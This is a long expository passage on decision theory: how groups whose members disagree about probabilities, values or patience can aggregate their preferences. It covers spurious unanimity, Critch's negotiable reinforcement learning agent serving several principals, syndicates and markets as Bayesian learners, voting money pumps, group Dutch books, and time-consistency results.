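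Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines how the group treats disputed ones. The proof begins with an event to which every member gives probability one half. Every member is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be too, and must therefore also give the event probability one half. Now suppose every member considers two events equally likely, but the members disagree about how likely they are. If the group thought one event more likely than the other, one could combine parts of these events into an event that every member gives probability one half and the group doesn't. So the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that the dependence is linear. The proof requires that events can be divided as finely as one likes.

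With equal weights, the group would give each duellist an even chance of winning and oppose the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argued only against society using the duellists' agreement to justify the duel, not against the duel itself. They noted a similar example by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but their average probabilities and average utilities together favour another. Raiffa would have chosen the option favoured by the averages.

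Since 2014 economists have also discussed a condition called no-betting Pareto, which counts a unanimous preference only if there is some single belief under which everyone would still have that preference. The duel fails this test, because the first duellist wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, and the second wants to fight only if the first's chance is below one sixth. Insurance can meet the condition. Suppose an umbrella seller earns $100 only if it rains, an ice cream seller earns $100 only if it doesn't, and each one's utility is the square root of their income. Each is 60 percent sure of good weather for their own business, so each has an expected utility of 6. If they agree to split the money, each gets $50 and a utility of about 7.1 whatever the weather. They would still want to split it if they both thought that rain had an even chance, so their agreement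 meets the condition. Qu has proposed another restriction, belief-consistent Pareto, which can justify a paternalistic government in stopping some trades between people with conflicting beliefs.

Such restrictions make sense for a government or an adviser, but they are much less convincing for a committee whose members have to agree to merge. Before the duel, each gentleman expects 0.10 from keeping his freedom to fight and 0 from joining a group that forbids it, so neither would join. Each might become less confident if he considered why the other was so sure, but if they remain confident, calling their agreement spurious gives them no reason to merge. The argument from mutually beneficial contracts therefore doesn't lead to a group with averaged beliefs.

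Averaging probabilities can also give inconsistent results when the group learns something new. Suppose two members put the chance of rain at 80 and 20 percent, then see dark clouds, which both think are twice as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities become 89 and 33 percent, which average 61. But a group that started with the average, 50 percent, and then updated would arrive at 67. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that, given continuity and a minimal form of unanimity, a group can have expected utility preferences and also update like a Bayesian only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. In this example, that means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The members' odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 before the clouds, so the group's are even. Afterwards they are 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, so the group's are 2 to 1, or 67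 percent, whether it combines the odds before or after updating. This makes the group's updating consistent, but it doesn't help the duellists, because their combined odds are even and their combined utility is still −4.

### Can the weather change the taste?

We could also let the group's utility for a prize depend on the circumstances. The pizza committee would then value pepperoni more in rain than in sunshine, though neither member does. Such dependence is normal in other cases. For example, money may be worth less to someone when dead than when alive, and insurance provides many other examples.

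Mongin examined this way out in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Suppose an insurer asks a panel of experts which policies they would prefer to sell, and wants its own preferences to respect whatever they agree on. If the insurer's utility can depend on circumstances in any way, the impossibility disappears, but we can no longer tell from the insurer's choices what it believes. For instance, halving the probability of rain and doubling every utility in rain leaves all its choices unchanged, once we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Mongin thought that accepting this would weaken Bayesianism, which is supposed to give people definite beliefs.

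Some stricter theories allow utility to vary with circumstances and still pin down the probabilities. One uses the preferences the agent would have if it held some other, specified beliefs. The agent's utilities are inferred from these hypothetical preferences, and its actual beliefs are then inferred from its actual choices. Mongin found that impossibility results return under such a theory, although they need stronger technical assumptions and may hold for only some circumstances. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) likewise found that two members can reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities depend on circumstances and can be identified.

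I don't think the loss of definite beliefs is a serious problem for avoiding exploitation. A group that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's beliefs, has complete preferences, satisfies independence and never overrides unanimity. If it makes one plan at the start and carries it out, nobody can exploit it. But it isn't a single agent with beliefs and values in the ordinary sense, and its members' influence on later decisions will shift with the evidence.

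### Giving up completeness

A veto committee has none of these problems. It prefers the duel to no duel because both members do, and it doesn't need a probability of its own. The impossibility theorems apply to groups that must have one probability function and one utility function, but the committee keeps a separate pair for each member.

A less drastic option is to give the group a single utility function and a range of probabilities, as in Bewley's theory. Danan and colleagues studied such groups in 2016, assuming that the members have ranges too and that for each member there is a pair of outcomes where only that member prefers one to the other. They found that if the group respects unanimity, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members', and its range must lie within the range of every member who has any weight. So members can disagree and all still have some weight, provided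 that at least one probability falls within everyone's range.

Suppose each duellist thinks his chance of winning is between 50 and 90 percent. Both then consider an even chance plausible, so the group can use that probability and give them both weight. At even odds each expects −2 from the duel, so neither prefers to fight, and the group has no spurious agreement to respect. If instead each is exactly 85 percent sure of winning, they have no probability in common, and the group has to ignore one of them.

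Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that even this compromise fails if the group also has to respect its members' doubts, meaning that it should not judge X to be at least as good as Y when no member does. This second kind of unanimity causes problems even when all the members have the same range of beliefs.

In their example, the politicians Ann and Bob compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20 and 80 percent. At 80 percent, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't judge the status quo to be at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at 20 percent. Under the new condition, the group therefore can't judge the status quo to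 be at least as good. But with equal weights, the reform is worse than the status quo in both states, because Ann's and Bob's values add up to −40 in each. Kurata and Nakamura proved that the group can satisfy the condition only if one member dictates its values, or if everyone with any weight has the same single probability.

They blamed spurious unanimity again, since Ann and Bob reach the same verdict by relying on opposite ends of the range. Their remedy is to apply the condition only where members don't disagree about which outcomes are better. Suppose the reform would give Ann and Bob 30 each in the first state and −70 each in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70 percent likely. Ann's range is 60 to 80 percent and Bob's is 20 to 30, so neither can judge the reform at least as good as the status quo. The earlier approach would still let the group settle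 on 80 percent and adopt it. Under the new condition, the group can't discard any combination of its members' probabilities. Since Ann considers 60 percent plausible and Bob 30, the group must consider at least one probability between those two plausible, and at any such probability the reform is worse than the status quo.

A veto committee satisfies both kinds of unanimity without any such restriction, because it judges X to be at least as good as Y only when every member does. In the first example, where Ann and Bob want opposite things, it would keep the status quo because neither is confident enough to support the reform. It would do this without having judged the status quo to be better.

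## How should one agent serve principals with different beliefs?

Committee members who disagree about probabilities usually can't merge into a single agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function. But they can still hire or build an agent to act for all of them, with a plan that maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such an agent has to do as it learns about the world. Over time, it has to favour the principals whose beliefs best predicted what it has seen. (A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts.)

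Critch was thinking of couples who share a household robot, and of nations that could either build a powerful AI system together or race to build separate ones. The more attractive each side finds the shared system, the less reason it has to race. The same mathematics applies to a trustee or a company.

### Betting on a cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and decide who gets it. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half a cake and 30 to a whole one. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one.

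If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead bet the cake on its colour, by programming the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

A robot can't carry out this bet if it looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Bob if r is below one third, gives it to Alice if r is above two thirds, and shares it if r is in between. If r is exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than half, so she would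 expect at most 20. Likewise, Bob would expect at most 20 if r is exactly two thirds.

### One world with a hidden coin

Critch described the robot's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that can't see everything. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state of the world, and then acts. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action. After a fixed number of steps the process ends, and a utility function scores the whole sequence of states. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions.

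Each principal has their own version of this process in mind. They may disagree about how the world changes, how observations reflect its state and what is worth having. They must agree on the possible actions, the possible observations and the number of steps, so that they can all evaluate the same policies.

Every Pareto optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]. The weights add up to one, and each principal calculates their expected utility from their own beliefs before the agent has observed anything. This sum is also the expected utility of an agent in a single imaginary world that begins with the hidden toss of a weighted coin. With probability w₁, the world works as the first principal believes, and the first principal's utility function counts. Otherwise, it works as the second principal believes, and the second principal's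 utility function counts. So a policy is Pareto optimal ex ante exactly when it is the best policy for some world of this kind. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma.

The lemma holds exactly under Critch's original definition, which counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless another policy is better for both principals. Critch and Russell used the usual, stricter definition. The lemma then needs a small correction because, if Bob has zero weight, a policy can be optimal for the imaginary world even though another policy would be better for Bob and no worse for Alice.

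### How observations change the weights

The agent in the imaginary world can't see how the coin landed, but its observations are evidence of the result. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. A red cake has probability 0.9 if Alice's beliefs are true and 0.1 if Bob's are, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the coin favoured Alice is 0.9. Giving Alice the cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot therefore gives Alice the cake, as the bet requires.

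In general, the probability that the coin favoured a given principal is proportional to w × P, where w is that principal's starting weight and P is the probability that their beliefs gave to the observations so far, given the agent's actions. The actions themselves aren't evidence, because the agent would have chosen them however the coin landed. At each step, the agent therefore picks the action that maximizes

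w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

where each expected utility now uses that principal's updated beliefs and assumes that the agent will follow the same rule later. One can compute the policy by starting from the last step and working backwards. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows this rule for some starting weights. Further principals simply add further terms.

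If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. The weights also stay the same if the principals disagree only about things the agent hasn't observed. Before the duel, an agent acting for the two duellists would have no evidence about who will win, so its weights would not change. It would still let them fight, because it judges each man's prospects by that man's own confidence.

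Both principals expect to gain influence from this arrangement. Alice thinks her share of the weight will probably rise from 50 to 90 percent, with a one in ten chance that it will fall to 10 percent, so she expects 82 percent on average. Bob expects the same for himself.

### How strong must the disagreement be?

Suppose the weights start out equal and each principal has confidence p in their own colour. If the cake is red, giving it to Alice scores 30p and sharing it scores 20p + 20(1 − p) = 20, so the robot will bet only if p is above two thirds. At 60 percent, each principal would expect 18 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing.

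There is a threshold because Alice and Bob value half a cake two thirds as much as a whole one, which makes them reluctant to gamble. If half a cake were worth 15, half as much as a whole one, any disagreement would be enough. People value small sums of money roughly in proportion to the amount, as in this second case. Critch and Russell mention two people who might bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, though neither would base any important decision on the answer.

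Repeated observations can make a bet worthwhile even when confidence is low. Suppose the robot sees a long series of cakes. Alice thinks each cake has a 60 percent chance of being red, independently of the others, while Bob thinks the chance is 40 percent. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5.

| Red cakes minus green cakes so far | Alice's share of the weight | What the robot does with the latest cake |
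|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Shares it |
| 1 | 60% | Shares it |
| 2 | 69% | Gives it to Alice |
| 3 | 77% | Gives it to Alice |

The robot always shares the first cake, but it gives the second to Alice if both cakes are red and to Bob if both are green. Alice and Bob each expect 20.4 on average from the second cake, slightly more than from sharing it. If 60 percent of the cakes really are red, Alice's lead will keep growing, and eventually Bob will almost never get any cake. If half are red, the lead will pass back and forth between them, and each will have long runs of getting everything.

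### Syndicates and markets

Economists had studied similar arrangements since the 1960s. Robert Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, solved a special case in which a syndicate, a group that shares a risky payoff, pays dividends over time. This syndicate acts like one person whose attitude to risk and probabilities combine those of its members. In 1968 Wilson asked when syndicates in general act this way.

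A group whose members have different beliefs can sometimes act like one person with a single belief, for example when every member's utility is the logarithm of their money. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent, Bob thinks it is 20 percent, and they have equal weight. The optimal rule for splitting the payoff gives Alice 80 percent if it rains and 20 percent if it doesn't, and Bob gets the rest. When they choose between projects, they then act like one person with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent.

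This doesn't contradict the theorems that rule out a compromise between people who differ in both beliefs and values, because the single utility function covers only the total payoff. If it also covered who gets what, the group would again have values that depend on the weather.

*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) uses a similar example to show that the result fails if one member's utility is logarithmic and the other's is the square root of their money. Such a pair gambles almost as if it held the first member's beliefs when the payoffs are very small and the second's when they are very large, so no single probability of rain fits both cases.

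Wilson concluded that a group with different beliefs acts like one person if and only if, in each state of the world, every member's share is a linear function of the payoff. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) found that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. In their counterexample, two members have logarithmic utilities and different beliefs, and a third has a square-root utility and beliefs that happen to equal the average of the other two's. The three together act like one person although their shares aren't linear, but the third member and one of the others couldn't do so as a pair. Amershi and Stoeckenius proved that linear shares are necessary if the smaller groups also act like one person, however the group is divided.

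In a market, traders' wealth functions like Critch's weights. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) calls the market "a Bayesian learner." Its traders have logarithmic utilities and buy tickets that each pay a dollar in one state of the world. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rich and equally patient, and again put the chance of rain at 80 and 20 percent. A rain ticket costs 50 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Alice spends 80 percent of her savings on rain tickets, and Bob spends 20 percent of his. If it rains, Alice ends up with four times as much money as Bob. Someone who initially considered their two theories equally likely and then updated by Bayes' rule would favor Alice's theory by the same ratio of four to one.

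Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who keeps consuming in the long run and whose consumption shrinks toward zero. Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose it rains half the time. Alice knows this but values next year's consumption at 90 percent of this year's, while Bob thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent but values next year's consumption at 95 percent. Bob will end up with almost everything. The result can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't bet on everything they disagree about.

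Rewarding accurate forecasts can also waste information. Suppose it rains half the time and two equally patient traders think the chance is 65 and 40 percent. The second is closer to the truth, so that trader's wealth grows until the price of a rain ticket settles near 40 cents, even though a suitable mixture of their beliefs would have been exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that markets in general, by selecting the most accurate trader, lose any accuracy they could gain by balancing opposite biases. Critch's agent has the same weakness, because its weights also end up with whichever principal is less wrong.

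### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple computer game where an agent moves around a grid. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20 percent chance of taking the agent to the wrong square. The researchers approximated the policy using 331 possible values of the weights.

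On a lake with no slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. The first principal had been certain that all eight would succeed, while the second gave this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favour. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

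They also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs. On the lake with no slipping, the second principal stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. On the slippery lake, the first principal lost hope at once. Principals in this position may be tempted to break the agreement.

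This experiment demonstrates the theorem more than it tests it, since the agent's policy was computed from the theorem. Reviewers of the paper for NeurIPS 2018 complained that the experiments were thin and that the agent could see its exact position, although the theory concerns agents that can't see everything. One reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from known models and doesn't learn from rewards. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto optimal policy when a fairer one was available.

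### What does the agent value?

In the imaginary world, where the state includes how the coin landed, Critch's agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. It has complete preferences and updates by Bayes' rule. In the real world there is no coin, and the agent's values seem to change when it sees the colour of a cake, even though neither principal's values change.

The coin ties each principal's values to that principal's beliefs, so the agent doesn't have fixed values and a separate set of beliefs. Any evidence for Alice's forecasts also counts in favour of her favourite pizza topping, so the agent can't conclude that Alice is right about the weather but Bob has better taste in pizza.

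Critch suggested that one could read the weights as the moral beliefs of an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct and treats its observations of the world as evidence. Critch called this interpretation "a bit unnatural", because the coin is a fiction and many people consider it a mistake to mix claims about what is with claims about what ought to be. But many people also feel that moral questions have right answers that one can find by observing the world. Critch speculated that someone whose mind roughly combined several outlooks in this way might feel that they were discovering a moral truth when their weights shifted. The theorem doesn't depend on this speculation about psychology.

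Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found that weights must also shift when the principals, or one person's competing goals, differ in patience. Suppose an agent chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses 10 percent of its value per day of delay. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20 in total, compared with 3.00 for working forever. But an agent that gives the two goals equal weight again each morning will always decide to play that day and start work the next, so it will never work and its total will be only 1.00.

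Pitis's solution is to multiply each goal's weight by its discount factor as time passes. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 2.70, and playing one more day before working scores 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each goal. Critch's agent can likewise replace its memory of past observations with a running weight for each principal, as long as it also tracks what each principal now believes about the world.

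### What the principals must know and reveal

Critch made the strong assumption that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for an event, those probabilities must be equal. So if Alice and Bob both update by Bayes' rule, they must have started with different priors. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Critch called Aumann's line of work really important and said that few people formally study how one person's beliefs bear on another's.

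If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, his confidence is evidence for her. She might offer him some of her weight in exchange for his information. Critch's rule doesn't account for this, and he listed it among several gaps in the theory.

Like Harsanyi's theorem, the rule doesn't determine the starting weights. Each principal will compare the policy with what they could get on their own, so if Alice could expect 28 without Bob's cooperation, she would turn down the bet. Even once the weights are chosen, more than one policy may be optimal. If Alice starts with nine elevenths of the weight and the cake is green, the robot is indifferent between sharing it and giving it to Bob. The same weights therefore allow a policy with expected payoffs of 27 each and one with 29 for Alice and 18 for Bob. Critch suggested making tiny changes to the utility functions to avoid such ties.

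Principals can also sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that they would have good reason to report accurately, because inaccurate beliefs lose weight, but the cake example shows an exception. Suppose that the weights start out equal, Bob is honest, and Alice understates her confidence by claiming that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, she now has 36 percent of the weight, which is just enough to make the robot split the cake evenly. By her real beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27 if she were honest, while Bob expects only 18 by his.

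People can misreport their values too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where people first choose among options for themselves while a robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose worse options in the first stage. A second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) found that when people obtain a large enough fraction of the rewards through their own actions, their choices straightforwardly reveal their preferences. This wouldn't stop Alice from lying about the cake, because she gives up nothing by lying.

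### Bets that rest on a mistake

Like the duel, Alice and Bob's agreement to bet is a case of spurious unanimity. Whatever the cake's colour, their utilities add up to 30 if they bet and 40 if they share. Pitis similarly objected that the outcome is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than its principals, and recommended trying to bring their probabilities together.

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) raised the same concern about financial markets in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. They proposed a way to rank market structures when people's beliefs differ, and described circumstances in which restrictions on trade, such as borrowing limits or transaction costs, are desirable.

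People can have reason to bet even when they agree about the probabilities. In the classical theory, expected utility maximizers who share the same beliefs, and whose total wealth is certain, should insure each other fully and never bet. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) adds a person who shares those beliefs but gives some probabilities more or less weight than an expected utility calculation would. Pareto optimal arrangements can then include bets, so a rule against betting on disagreements wouldn't prevent all betting.

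As with the duel, the objection matters more to an outsider than to Alice and Bob, who would both rather own a robot that bets. Critch and Russell suggested that future work should help principals share information before they settle on a policy, perhaps in exchange for changes to their weights. If Alice and Bob talk and their confidence falls to 60 percent each, and their weights are equal, the robot will share a single cake even if nobody forbids the bet.

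## Which group decision rules can be exploited, and which last?

People who can't merge into one agent and haven't hired an agent to act for all of them still need a rule for making decisions together. Under some rules, an outsider can drain the group's resources with a series of offers. Other rules prevent this only if members keep promises they may come to regret. So we need to ask whether an outsider can exploit a group that follows the rule, and whether the members will keep following it.

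### Voting in circles

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote. Alice ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B. The group holds A. A trader offers three swaps in turn and charges $30 for each, or $10 per member.

| Offer | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B for C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A for B | Yes | No | Yes |

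If everyone cares more about the options than about $10, each swap passes by two votes to one. The group ends up with A again and is $90 poorer. All three members would have voted against the swaps as a package.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz described a person who compares 100 options in 100 respects. The options form a circle in which each step is better in 99 respects and worse in one. A committee of 100, with each member ranking the options by a different respect, could go around the same circle even if every swap needed 99 votes.

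Foresight protects the group only if the trader gives up easily. If the trader leaves after the first refusal, foresighted voters swap A for C and then stop, as the dean's candidate did. But Rabinowicz considered a trader who repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Suppose the trader has time for three offers. The group will accept the last one, because a majority always prefers the next option in the circle. Accepting an earlier offer therefore leaves the group one step further around the circle than refusing it. At the first offer, the voters are in effect choosing between A with three fees paid and B with two. Alice and Carol prefer A to B, so they vote yes, and they vote yes to the other two offers for the same reason.

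Rabinowicz was writing about a single agent, and he didn't think the pump proved cyclic preferences irrational, since an agent may have good grounds for preferences that cost it money. The argument also assumes that voters who see an irrational vote would still expect future votes to be rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz called this kind of assumption implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* and offered a simpler pump.

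A group can also lose to someone inside it who controls which proposals come to a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and a chair who makes one proposal in each of three rounds. The chair ranks four policies w-x-y-z, from best to worst. The voters rank them z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x, and the current policy is z. The chair proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z.

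The voters in this example look ahead. In the first round they know that approving y will lead to w and that rejecting it will lead to x, and two of them prefer w to x. Earlier work had suggested that foresight limits a chair's power, but it assumed that the chair fixes the list of proposals in advance. With these preferences, the best a chair could get from a fixed list is x. A chair who can respond to each vote can do better if there is a deadline, but has much less power if members can reopen the question forever.

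Ali and colleagues also proved that when members can transfer money to one another, the chair can get her favourite result under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. The result depends on mild assumptions, such as that voters break ties consistently. In each round, the chair can take the share of at least one member whose vote she doesn't need, so she needs at most as many rounds as there are voters. She can't do this to a committee that requires unanimity, because she needs every member's vote.

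### Two tickets from one stranger

Disagreement about facts can expose a group to losses even without a vote. Suppose someone will draw a ball that is either red or green. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. An outsider sells Alice a ticket that pays $1 on red and Bob a ticket that pays $1 on green, for 80 cents each. Each expects to gain 10 cents. The outsider collects $1.60 and pays out $1 whatever the colour, so Alice and Bob together lose 60 cents.

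This is a Dutch book against a group. In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew (2022) proves that an outsider can always find such bets if two members assign different probabilities to the same claim, and credits the idea to Ryder and Gillies. The proof treats the two members like one person with two different prices for the same ticket.

But as with the bet where a broker kept $1 of the pot, only people who share their money are certain to lose. Gillies applied the argument only to groups whose members share a purpose and can communicate well. Pettigrew interprets these conditions broadly, so that the group must have an aim, such as the greatest total benefit for its members, and some way to reach agreement.

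Suppose Alice and Bob do share a purse. Alice believes her own ticket gains them 10 cents on average and Bob's loses them 70, so she wants to buy hers whether or not he buys his. Bob reasons the same way about his. Both would rather buy neither ticket than both, but if each can spend alone, both will buy. If every purchase needs both signatures, each blocks the other's ticket and the outsider gets nothing.

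Pettigrew doesn't think that one possible sure loss is enough to fault a group, because disagreement might benefit the group in other situations. So he considers every decision the members might face, weighted by its probability. For example, a bookmaker offers Alice and Bob one ticket each on red, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and each buys if the price is below their own probability for red. Averaged over the possible prices, they gain 59 cents in total if the ball is red and lose 41 cents if it is green. If both had a probability of 0.5, they would gain 75 cents or lose 25, which is 16 cents better in either case. This argument still depends on the members' total money, so it gives people who don't care about the total no reason to agree.

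Even a group with common goals need not bet as a Dutch book requires. In *Bets on hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) examined a puzzle in which people with the same goals and initial probabilities learn different things and then decide separately. An outsider seems able to make a Dutch book against them. Bovens and Rabinowicz argued that this Dutch book is flawed because it treats people's degrees of belief as the rates at which they should bet.

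### Trading with each other first

Alice and Bob can keep their different beliefs and still prevent the ticket seller from exploiting them if they bet against each other first. Suppose each has $10 and each one's utility is the logarithm of their money. At even odds, both want to bet $8. Alice will then have $18 if the ball is red and $2 if it is green, and Bob will have the reverse.

An extra dollar is worth nine times as much to Alice when she has $2 as when she has $18. This cancels her nine-to-one odds on red, so she would now pay at most 50 cents for another ticket on red. Bob would pay at most 50 cents for one on green. The outsider can collect no more than $1 for two tickets that together pay out $1.

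The same reasoning explains why nobody could make a sure profit from the market for peppers and mushrooms. If an outsider can make a sure profit by trading with several members, the members could have made the equivalent trades with one another and kept that profit. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, noted that welfare economists call the absence of sure profits Pareto optimality. In their view, this condition describes the rationality of the market itself, and individual traders appear to optimize only as a consequence. An outsider can exploit members who act separately, because their prices can stay far apart.

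Cooperation may even let members take a sure profit from outsiders. Suppose Alice can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 on red, and Bob, who uses a different bookmaker, can buy one for 40 cents that pays $1 on green. Each purchase alone is a gamble. If they buy both and agree that the winner will pay the loser 50 cents, each gains 10 cents for certain. *Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation* (2023) calls such a plan a collective arbitrage.

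An employer who pays several experts for forecasts faces the same risk. Suppose each expert receives $1 minus the square of the difference between their forecast and the truth, so that anyone acting alone does best by reporting honestly. Whatever the colour, Alice and Bob receive $1.18 between them if they report 0.9 and 0.1, but $1.50 if they both report 0.5. According to *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), every payment rule of this standard kind allows such collusion when experts disagree, but some less familiar rules reward honesty and prevent it.

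### When members differ in patience

A group can also work against itself when its members agree about the facts but discount the future differently. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.5, meaning that a benefit next period is worth half its present value to her, and Bob has a discount factor of 0.9. They share all benefits and give their utilities equal weight. If they can have 10 units now or 14 next period, they take the 10, because their average discount factor is 0.7 and 14 × 0.7 = 9.8.

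If the group considers the same choice one period earlier, it prefers to wait. The average discount factor is 0.7 for one period and (0.25 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.53 for two, so the 10 units are worth 7.0 and the 14 units are worth 7.42.

At both times, Alice prefers the 10 and Bob prefers the 14. But Alice values anything distant so little that Bob's preference decides the earlier comparison.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose the group is due to receive 10 units on Tuesday. On Monday it pays a small fee to get 14 on Wednesday instead. On Tuesday it pays another small fee to have the 10 immediately, so it has paid two fees to get back what it started with. A unanimity committee would make neither swap, because Alice would veto the first.

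Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem isn't specific to equal weights. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- All members consume the same stream of benefits, or can at least work out their own utility from the group's decision.
- Each member adds up the utility of all periods, discounted at a constant rate. Utility increases smoothly with consumption.
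- The group also has a smooth utility function over streams.
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Putting the same extra period in front of two streams never changes how the group ranks them, and periods in which two streams are identical don't affect the ranking.

The last assumption is their definition of time consistency. Under all five assumptions, the group must use one member's discount factor and ignore all members whose discount factors differ from it. If no two members share a discount factor, one member is a dictator.

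Suppose the group compromises by discounting at 0.7, the average of Alice's and Bob's factors, and utility is proportional to the amount consumed. Consider a change that adds 47 units now, removes 140 next period and adds 100 in the period after that. The change is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to Alice and 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to Bob, but 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 to the group, so the group rejects something both members want. Jackson and Yariv showed how to construct such a change for any discount factor that doesn't belong to a member. The change must span at least three periods, because with only two, a group using the average would accept any change that both members want.

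Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv also proved that majority rule produces cyclic preferences over some set of plans if three or more people differ only in patience and no majority shares a discount factor.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, objected that the theorem's definition of consistency is too strict. It requires the group both to carry out its plans and to rank future streams the same way at every date. If we drop the second requirement, the group can be consistent without a dictator, but it has to follow Pitis's rule and multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about groups that save and consume together.

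Under this rule, if Alice and Bob have equal weight on Monday, Alice has 36 percent of the weight on Tuesday. The group then values 14 units on Wednesday at 10.6, which is more than the 10 it could take on Tuesday, so it keeps to its plan to wait. It gets the same result if it binds itself on Monday to wait for the 14. In both cases Alice loses 3 by Tuesday's valuation, because she values the 14 at only 7 and the group could have taken the 10. If the weights keep shifting, she will have less than 0.3 percent of the weight after ten periods.

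Jackson and Yariv's experiment shows that people don't use one fixed discount rate for a mixed group, but it doesn't show that they would break their plans. Participants chose between streams of rewards for others, whose discount factors the experimenters had set. Three quarters of the participants leaned towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent. But as Millner and Heal pointed out, nobody made a plan and later got the chance to abandon it.

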